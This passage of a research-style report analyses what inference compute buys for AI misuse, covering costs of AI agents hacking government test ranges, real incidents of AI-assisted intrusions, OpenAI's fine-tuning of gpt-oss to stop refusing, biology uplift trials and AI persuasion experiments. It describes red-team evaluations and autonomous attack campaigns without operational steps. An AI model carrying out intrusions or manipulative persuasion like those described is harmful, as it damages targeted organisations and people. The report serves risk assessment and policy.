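The most expensive published runs are from November 2026, when AISI tried OpenAI's latest models on a much harder test, its hardened range Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design.

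| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this was the model's best run, not a typical one. Building a network and breaking into it are different tasks, so the run time isn't comparable to the five months AISI spent building the range, though some news coverage contrasted the two.

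Both Astra models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Every completed run of both models succeeded, so the cost per success is the cost of a run.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real intrusion. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9 reports that no security team was watching the network and that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The models had no login details but started as if an attacker already had a foothold. The $168 therefore excludes the cost of gaining that foothold.

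Even with those advantages, the price is low for what the model did. A completed attack on a hardened network cost less than four times as much as a GLM-5.2 run that stalled on a weakly defended one, so price does not explain the gap between today's open-weight models and the strongest closed ones.

### From a run to FLOP

A run of 100 million tokens on a model with 40 billion active parameters takes about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, by the standard approximation 2 × N × T, where N is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens. Reaching the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 1.25 million such runs, which would cost about $58 million at GLM-5.2's price of $46 a run.

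The approximation leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the ones before it. In a standard design, attention adds about this much arithmetic for every token processed:

4 × layers × width × number of earlier tokens

Here width is the number of values each layer uses to represent a token. With 60 layers, a width of 6,000 and 100,000 earlier tokens, attention adds about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The basic formula gives 0.8 × 10^11, so the true figure would be nearly three times that. Many recent models use forms of attention that need less compute, which reduces the difference.

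Caching lowers the estimate. If 94 million of the 100 million tokens are reread text whose calculations the provider has stored, the model does the full arithmetic for only the other 6 million. The basic formula then gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, one-sixteenth of the original estimate. Both corrections are large, but neither brings a single run near 10^25 FLOP.

FLOP also can't be converted directly into time or money, because chips rarely run at full speed. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At full speed, it would take a little over two hours to perform 8 × 10^18 FLOP, and at 20% of full speed, about 11 hours. Wei and colleagues paid at most $4.50 per GPU-hour. At that price, the computation would cost about $10 at full speed and $50 at 20%. These rough estimates are in the same range as AISI's prices.

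### Hardware

Anyone who runs downloaded weights without a hosting company needs enough memory to hold them. The amount depends on the total number of parameters, including those that are inactive for a given token:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

| Total parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
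| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

Storing parameters in fewer bits saves memory but makes them less precise, which can reduce output quality. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and long agent runs need a lot of it.

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. A 32-billion-parameter model, the size of the one Wei and colleagues tested, fits on one H100 at 16 bits per parameter and on a high-end gaming card at 4 bits. A trillion-parameter model is far too large for a home computer. It needs a server with eight H100s even at 4 bits, and two such servers at 8 bits.

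High purchase prices do little to limit who can run a large model occasionally, because people can rent the hardware. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, a server with eight H100s costs $36 an hour. If the same server cost $300,000 to buy, before electricity, that money would cover more than 8,000 hours of rental, or almost a year of continuous use.

A private server can still cost more per run than a hosted service. One agent writing a million new tokens at 50 tokens per second would take about five and a half hours and use $200 of server time, compared with $46 for a GLM-5.2 run at list prices. Most of the server's capacity would go unused, because the chips have to load the active parameters from memory for every token, even when serving a single agent. Hosting companies spread that work over many customers at once. If twenty runs could share the private server without slowing down, each would cost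 about $10.

The cost of privacy is thus a few hundred dollars for a single long run, and less per run for someone making many.

### How fast prices are falling

Prices have fallen so quickly that any figure from mid-2026 will soon be out of date. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year.

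Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example of a steeper price decline. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. The example is far from typical, since a 13-fold annual decline would have produced a fall of only about 47-fold in that time.

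Other estimates are lower or vary more:

- Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell by 5 to 10 times per year.
- Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range.
- An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found annual declines of 9 to 900 times, depending on the level of performance.

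The earlier analysis compared prices per token, so it is less useful for models that write long chains of reasoning. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many more tokens per answer.

Token prices alone have fallen much more slowly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Most of the decline in the cost of reaching a given level of performance must therefore come from smaller models matching older, larger ones, and from models using fewer tokens. In an example from Epoch AI, reaching about 27% on a difficult mathematics benchmark took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million in December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold.

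This decline weakens part of Ord's argument about open-weight models. Epoch AI argues that the burden of paying for each task is temporary because the cost of any fixed capability falls so fast. If costs fell tenfold each year, a $50,000 barrier would shrink to $500 in two years.

None of Roodman's five benchmarks tests hacking, but the limited evidence from security tests suggests that costs are falling there too. On Zero Energy, the median cost fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that successful runs with GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than those with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token, so the newer model needed fewer tokens or cheaper types of token.

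If the cost of hacking fell by a factor of 5 to 13 each year, a $168 attack on a network like Zero Energy would cost between $13 and $34 a year later. The decline may be slower for long attacks than for exam questions. Epoch AI suggests that models below a certain size may never be good general agents, and that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and to score disproportionately well on benchmarks. A small model that matches an older one on science questions could still fail partway through a 15-hour intrusion.

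## What stands between a test result and real harm

GLM-5.2's $46 run and GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 run were both on unmonitored networks. As of July 2026, AISI's ranges also left out the initial break-in and had no defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts. Most also contained a planted attack route. More compute could make up for some of these differences, but it could also make an attack on a defended network less likely to succeed.

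### What more compute can offset

An attack on a real company has an extra first stage, getting into the network. If an attacker gets into 2% of the companies they try and completes the attack at 60% of those, the overall success rate is 1.2%, and even a perfect agent inside the network could raise it only to 2%. Compute helps more if the attacker uses it to try more companies, though it does little against a particular company that has left nothing exposed.

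The lack of a planted route matters less if the attacker can get a copy of the software the target uses. An agent can search the copy for unknown flaws until the budget runs out, without anyone at the target noticing. A strong enough model can also find unplanned routes on a live network, as OpenAI's latest models did on Zero Energy. A weaker model that can't recognise the flaws gains nothing from a longer search.

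Defenders change the value of a long run, because an intruder who stays longer has more chances of being caught. If defenders have a chance h of catching the intruder in each hour, and success comes only at the end of a run of T hours, then:

chance of success = (success rate without defenders) × (1 − h)^T

Suppose a 10-hour run succeeds 30% of the time on an undefended range and a 20-hour run succeeds 40% of the time. If h, the hourly chance of detection, is 1%, the longer run succeeds 33% of the time and the shorter one 27%. If h is 5%, those figures fall to 14% and 18%. The longer run then does worse because the risk of detection compounds every hour, while the extra 10 hours add only 10 percentage points to the undefended success rate.

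Nobody has published a value of h for an AI agent, but data on human intruders give a rough idea of how quickly defenders react. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. In 2025, the median intruder was inside a network for 14 days before anyone noticed, and defenders noticed about 42% of intruders within a week. If the chance of detection was constant over that week, defenders would notice about 5% of intruders within 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, and about 13% within GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours.

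At that pace, most runs would finish before anyone reacted. But an agent may be easier to notice than a careful person. The ranges don't reward stealth, so a high score doesn't show whether a model can avoid detection. Mandiant's figures also cover only the intrusions it investigated, and a bank with a round-the-clock security team will react faster than a small firm without one.

Defenders can buy compute too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models breached its systems. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence against one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.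 Compute is therefore more useful to whichever side can act on the results sooner, so organisations that are slow to install fixes benefit less from it.

### Costs that token prices leave out

The token price doesn't include the operator's time. Someone has to choose the target, set up the agent, notice when it goes wrong and finish what it can't do. If a person who earns $100 an hour spends five hours supervising a $168 run, their time costs $500, about three times as much as the tokens.

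Infrastructure is another cost, particularly for an attacker who wants to avoid hosting companies. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary by George Balston for the British defence think tank RUSI, estimates that hardware able to run a leading open-weight model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000–260,000 to buy or £31,000–34,000 a month to rent. Renting by the hour is far cheaper for someone who needs only a few runs, but a rental company may keep records of its customers.

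A failed attempt can also cost more than the tokens it used. If each failure alerts the target, the attacker loses the access and has to find another way in. With C as the token cost of an attempt, B as the cost of replacing lost access and p as the chance of success:

cost per success = (C + (1 − p) × B) / p

At $46 per attempt and a 10% success rate, tokens cost an average of $460 per success. If an attacker must also spend $500 (an invented figure) to replace lost access after each of the nine failed attempts, the total rises to $4,960.

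The risk of arrest also grows with the number of attacks. An attacker with a 1% chance of being identified in each attack has a 63% chance of being identified at least once in a hundred. Cheap compute makes a hundred attacks affordable but doesn't lower that risk. The risk matters much less to an attacker who works for a government, or to a criminal whose country doesn't cooperate with foreign police.

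A criminal also has to turn access into money. An agent that completes all 32 steps of The Last Ones has not yet made any money. In a ransomware attack, the victim has to decide to pay, and the gang has to receive the money without revealing its identity. A spy who wants only the data can skip this stage.

When these other costs are large, cheaper tokens barely reduce the total cost of an attack. If an attack costs $50 in tokens and $950 in everything else, a tenfold fall in token prices reduces the total by 4.5%. AI can reduce the total more when it replaces skilled labour. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours for The Last Ones, which comes to $2,000 at $100 an hour. The rough estimate of $460 per completed attack with Kimi K3 is less than a quarter of that.

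Some of these costs fell before AI agents could hack. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how criminals could already get ready-made phishing kits and ransomware platforms from other criminals. An AI agent is an alternative to those services, so it adds less than a comparison with an unaided novice would suggest.

### Which attackers could afford the published budgets

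Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wrote it mainly for developers of open-weight models. The money levels are based on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. The table compares these levels with the AI costs in this reference, converting RUSI's figures at $1.35 to the pound.

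| Level | Budget | Past spending at this level | AI costs at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at most $75 | 21 range runs with GLM-5.2, or 5 Zero Energy runs with GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Low | $1,000–$50,000 | Attempted bombing of an airliner in 2009 | A month's rent for hardware that can run a leading open-weight model |
| Moderate | $50,000–$1 million | September 11 attacks, about $900,000 | Buying that hardware |
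| High | $1–10 million | Campaigns by the ransomware gang Conti | Large-scale retraining of an open-weight model for misuse |
| Substantial | Over $10 million | Sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, about $69 million | Training a frontier model from scratch |

Every published run fits within the lowest level. If Kimi K3 costs as much to run as GLM-5.2 and completes The Last Ones in one run out of ten, $1,000 would pay for enough runs for an 89% chance of completing the range at least once. The price of inference therefore excludes almost nobody who is seriously considering an attack.

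Money was probably not the main obstacle before AI either. Zhang's main source is a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The plots show only that people who plan serious harm often do so on small budgets, since none of them were cyberattacks. For hacking, Zhang cites a RAND scale that describes a "professional opportunistic" attacker as one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. That budget would pay for about 60 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy.

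Conti spent millions, but it broke up in 2022, before AI agents could do this kind of work. Its spending therefore reflects the costs that token prices leave out.

Zhang's example of a criminal group shows how knowledge and time might limit attackers more than money does. The group has five members, good AI skills, a budget of $50,000 to $1 million, and less than a week. It has limited knowledge of hacking and of its targets, and Zhang suggests that AI would help most by filling that gap. The group could afford more than a thousand range runs with GLM-5.2, but even a full week would allow only about ten 15.4-hour runs one after another.

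At least one developer once expected compute to be a much larger expense. A 2024 safety policy from the AI company Magic, included in Zhang's survey of twelve developers' policies, describes a danger level at which a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. That budget is about 6,000 times the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. Critical infrastructure may be much harder to attack than a range, but it would now be wrong to assume that only well-funded attackers can pay for long runs.

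Zhang also found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. Without such a description, an evaluator has no basis for deciding whether a test should allow five attempts or a hundred.

### Incidents involving open-weight models

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that attackers had targeted Ukrainian government bodies with malware called LameHug. While running, the malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the same open-weight model that Wei and colleagues tested. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

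The attack needed too little inference to be identified by any rule based on the amount of compute used. Processing 10,000 tokens with a model of that size takes about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed can do in less than a second.

A better-documented case came a year later, in July 2026, when Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking individual used a DeepSeek model as an autonomous hacking agent. The targets were in three countries, including China and Malaysia. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) lists three flaws that the agent tried to exploit on its own. Ordinary access controls stopped all three attempts. The individual had more success working by hand, stealing data in one case and running commands on a target's system in another, but didn't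 fully compromise any intended target.

Unit 42 nevertheless regards the campaign as proof of a working autonomous capability, and argues that the technical barrier is low and falling. Three failures are too few to contradict that, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail three times in a row about one time in eight. But the campaign doesn't show that the agent could complete an attack, and a larger token budget would not have removed the access controls that stopped it.

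Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) makes the broadest claim, reporting that groups linked to the Chinese state have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop malware. TeamT5, the Taiwanese security company behind the figure, couldn't always identify which model the groups used, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from changes in staffing or orders. If the estimate is roughly right, though, open-weight models have contributed to real attacks mainly by saving experienced hackers time.

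Price seems to affect which model attackers choose. TeamT5's chief analyst says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is capable, cheap and lightly restricted, according to an August 2026 report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest. They have kept using it even though Kimi K3 is more capable. Groups that could afford a stronger model have apparently decided they don't need one for most of their work.

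Criminals have also shown interest in stronger models. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* describes discussions of GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums soon after its release in June 2026. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that much of the AI-generated malware seen in real attacks was not very good, and that attackers were not yet skilled enough at using AI to achieve their ambitions.

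None of these cases proves that the misuse depended on the weights being published. An attacker can use an open-weight model through a hosting company, as LameHug did, much like a closed one. Downloadable weights matter most when the attacker needs to modify the model or avoid a company that could cut off access. TeamT5's researchers say hackers value DeepSeek partly because it can be customised, which is some evidence that open weights matter to hackers.

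### Incidents involving closed or unidentified models

RUSI's commentary found that most documented criminal use of AI up to September 2026 involved closed models. One such case had clearer results than the DeepSeek campaign. A single hacker used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies, according to an OALABS Research report described in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. The attacks were only partly automated.

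GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, so an open-weight model could probably now support similar attacks. The main difference between this hacker and less successful ones may be skill. Lawfare similarly concludes that open-weight models in general speed up experts' work but can't yet run a whole campaign on request.

Other reports don't identify the model:

- Unit 42 investigated an intrusion in which an attacker used several "frontier" AI agents in parallel. It took ten hours, and the agents left behind an 80-page audit of the victim's security.
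- In November 2026, Unit 42 reported that attackers had used an open-source agent framework to breach semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations autonomously. Such a framework is a scaffold and can run a closed model, so this isn't necessarily a case of open-weight misuse.
- RUSI cites a Google report from May 2026 on criminals who were preparing a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw. Google had high confidence that they had developed the exploit with AI.

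The first two cases suggest that autonomous agents can already do serious damage to real organisations. Without knowing which models the attackers used, nobody can tell whether they paid a closed provider or ran downloaded weights.

Most publicly reported misuse involves closed models, which may be partly because OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor their own services and publish accounts of the misuse they find. Nobody can monitor a model on a private server in the same way. Hosting companies could monitor the open-weight models they serve, but RUSI reviewed the public documentation of five prominent hosts and found that none described a mandatory safety filter on all requests.

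### Official assessments

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has become more concerned over the past two years. In 2025, it judged that AI would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least about 95% in British intelligence assessments) make parts of cyber intrusions more effective and efficient up to 2027, leading to more frequent and intense attacks. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks but not change what attackers want. This fits the TeamT5 account, in which existing groups do more of what they already did.

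NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that "for decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap". In December, NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models had changed the risks they face.

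The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning in June. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets it as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking capabilities from people who would misuse them, partly because open-weight models are now almost as capable as closed ones.

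These agencies see classified reports of attacks, so their judgement deserves weight. But the warnings about infrastructure are forecasts, and an agency that wants organisations to improve their security has a reason to stress the danger.

### Two readings of the exploitation figures

The number of recorded software vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. According to VulnCheck, a security company that tracks which flaws attackers use, the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

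One reading is that AI's ability to find flaws has not led to attacks. Finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and attackers still need skilled people, a way in and a way to profit. Baker's comments about poor malware and the failures of the DeepSeek agent are consistent with this, as is the fact that most of the cases with known models were partly automated attacks.

However, if attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws while the total grows, the number they exploit grows too. At 1.4%, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws recorded in one year and 1,400 of 100,000 recorded the next. VulnCheck's figure therefore implies that attackers exploited about twice as many flaws as before. If the extra flaws had all been obscure ones that only defenders cared about, the share should have fallen by about half.

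Alternatively, attacks may be lagging behind or going unseen. Attackers have had only weeks to exploit a flaw recorded in November, and victims may take months to notice. In Mandiant's data, about 12% of intruders were inside a network for more than six months before being detected. Attacks that use open-weight models may be especially hard to trace. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* explains that Unit 42 saw the DeepSeek campaign in such detail only because the agent accidentally exposed its own files. A more careful operator might have left no sign that AI was involved. Lee's *Dark models* (2026) argues that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish.

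The share of software flaws that attackers exploit is also a poor measure of harm. It counts a flaw once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, and it misses intrusions that rely on stolen passwords. State-linked groups could double their attacks, as TeamT5 estimates, without exploiting any additional flaws.

The evidence best fits a modest version of the first reading. AI has helped people who could already hack do more hacking, but fully autonomous attacks with open-weight models have had little confirmed success. The second reading remains plausible because investigators can rarely identify the model used. VulnCheck's later counts could help show which reading is right. If attacks are merely lagging, the exploited share of 2026's flaws should rise well above 1.4% in 2027, and the increase should be larger than it was for earlier years' flaws at the same age.

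## What inference buys in biology, persuasion and fraud

An agent attacking a computer can often test within seconds whether an exploit works. People who misuse a model in biology, persuasion or fraud get slower or less reliable feedback. How much extra inference helps them depends largely on how easily they can tell whether an output worked.

Suppose an output costs C in tokens and V to check, and it works with probability p. Then:

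cost per success = (C + V) / p

If an output costs $1 and works 5% of the time, a success costs $20 on average when checking is free and $40,020 when each check costs $2,000. Halving the price of tokens saves $10 in both cases, which is half the total in the first and almost nothing in the second. Raising the success rate to 10% halves both totals. When checks are expensive, generating many outputs helps little, but a run that produces a better output can still be valuable. When there is no check, extra outputs help only if the user can choose among them better than at random.

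In biology, checking whether a model's output works requires laboratory work, which is slow and expensive. A persuader can survey people before and after a conversation, but one person's answers are weak evidence of whether the approach works. A fraudster learns that a scam has worked when the money arrives, but by then has already approached the target.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss could become if another group kept training it after release. They assumed that the group had machine-learning expertise and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version for biology, with a web browser, and another for hacking. They compared both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, and also compared the biology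 version with three open-weight models.

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

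On four more tests, run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. This conclusion contributed to its decision to release the model.

The comparison probably exaggerates the lead of gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't give the other open-weight models the same training. A small lead is only partly reassuring, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little to the last, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge.

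OpenAI also tested whether more inference would help in biology. It had several copies of the model answer each multiple-choice question independently and took the most common answer, a method called consensus, but this didn't improve scores.

Majority voting makes a model more likely to return the answer it already gives most often, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose each question has two plausible answers, and the model picks the right one 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. With eleven votes per question, its accuracy rises to about 75% on the first half and falls to about 25% on the second, so its average accuracy stays at 50%.

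This result covers only one method on one multiple-choice test, so it doesn't rule out gains from a long run with a browser or other tools. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to browsing and the end of refusals. Browsing uses inference compute too, but it helps by bringing in new information.

The hacking version improved less. OpenAI trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, and its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. The browser helped little because the model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found useful information in only 4%.

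OpenAI's estimate of 367 attempts per task on those exercises comes from a modified pass@k formula:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here α accounts for similarity between attempts. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 367 attempts are equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. An evaluator with an answer key could also calculate pass@k for biology questions, but it would be a poor measure of misuse because a user wouldn't have the key.

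### Later open-weight models

Newer open-weight models are close to the best closed ones on scientific knowledge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 90.9% for Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for GPT-5.5. The Next Web reported that SaferAI put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks that had both legitimate and harmful uses.

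CAISI also asked models sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. The test measures whether a model complies and how much relevant detail it gives, not whether the answer is correct. A detailed but wrong answer can therefore score high, even though following it might waste weeks of the user's work.

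These results give a single score for each model, so they don't show whether a larger token budget would improve its performance in biology. Extra tokens had only a weak effect on HealthBench's medical questions, which suggests they may not help much in biology either.

### Whether models help novices

Researchers use uplift trials to measure what people can do with a model's help, which the model's own test scores don't show. In these trials, some participants can use AI and others have only the internet.

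The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two early trials in which AI had no significant effect. In an OpenAI trial, 100 people used either GPT-4 or the internet alone, and the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. In a RAND exercise, AI made no significant difference to the viability of attack plans.

Later trials with stronger models found large effects on written and computer-based work. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate rose by less than 4.7-fold. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have.

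In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The headline result, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is also an odds ratio; accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

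The novices often did worse than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, novices with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. Longer sessions helped on most of the benchmarks, where the scores of novices with AI rose over time while those of the internet group barely changed. But the novices lost some of the benefit of the models' ability when they decided which advice to follow.

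When novices in the same study said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average with AI and about 35% without it. Most of the AI group (83%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed. A novice's confidence is therefore a poor guide to which answers are correct, and generating more answers would give the novice more wrong ones to believe.

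The trial has limits. Ten participants did all the written and multiple-choice work, and everyone knew whether they had AI. On one task, where participants received the key scientific paper in advance, AI made no significant difference. The named models were all closed, but about 90% of the AI group gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, so most of them were not held back by lack of access to an open-weight model.

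### Why laboratory work may be the limit

The largest trial in a physical laboratory found much less benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading closed models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete harmless tasks that stood in for parts of a more dangerous workflow. They could try each task as often as they liked, and the models' safety classifiers were switched off.

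| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

Neither difference in completion rates was statistically significant. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four of them with AI, so the trial couldn't have reliably detected even a doubling of the odds. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The evidence is consistent with a modest benefit for novices using mid-2025 models and makes a very large one unlikely.

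The novices used few tokens. The heaviest user consumed 1.4 million in eight weeks, which would cost $7 at $5 per million. That person also had up to 156 hours of laboratory time. Any realistic value for those hours, the equipment and the materials would far exceed $7, so cheaper inference would hardly have changed the total cost of the work.

Hong and colleagues found no significant link between token use and success on the easiest core task, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit. AISI reports that in its laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. Neither result shows what effect extra tokens have, because participants chose how much to use the models. People who are struggling may ask more questions, and so may people who have made enough progress to have more to ask.

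Text may have had limited value because handling equipment is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most technical analysis. The group with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

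Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and left out the acquisition of materials, which probably makes real misuse look easier, since both would be obstacles outside the trial. But their participants were novices with four hours of AI training, which probably makes misuse look harder. The 2026 review suggests that people with some university-level biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Newer models, or tools that automate laboratory work, could also change the result.

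Better inference could still matter if it produced instructions that worked the first time, since each failed experiment is expensive. The trials don't show whether it can, because they compared people with and without AI and didn't test different token budgets.

### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments led by AISI and was later published in *Science*. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in average agreement between people whom a model tried to persuade and a control group, so an effect of 9 points does not mean that the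 model converted 9% of people.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical further training | 1.83 |
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Further training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| The best of eight prompting strategies, compared with a basic instruction | 2.29 |
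| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.43 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but differences in post-training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. Telling models to emphasise facts and evidence was the most effective prompting strategy, but it also made their claims less accurate. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to have caused the gain, because when the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

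Choosing the best of several replies uses extra inference, though Hackenburg and colleagues also describe it as post-training. They used repeated sampling with a learned verifier: at each turn, the model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models, the gain matched what the study's results would predict from about 20 to 30 times as much training compute.

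With this method, the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, rose from about 6 points to 9. That at least matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with an estimated 50 times as much compute. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, at nearly 12 points. A specially trained version of GPT-4o chose the Llama model's replies, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone could get the same result using only open-weight models.

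Choosing among replies helped closed models much less, adding 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest those models' replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference.

#### What a conversation costs

If a model writes seven replies of about 250 tokens each in a plain conversation, and rereads the conversation each time, it processes roughly 10,000 tokens. That costs about half a cent at $0.46 per million tokens, GLM-5.2's average price in AISI's cyber tests.

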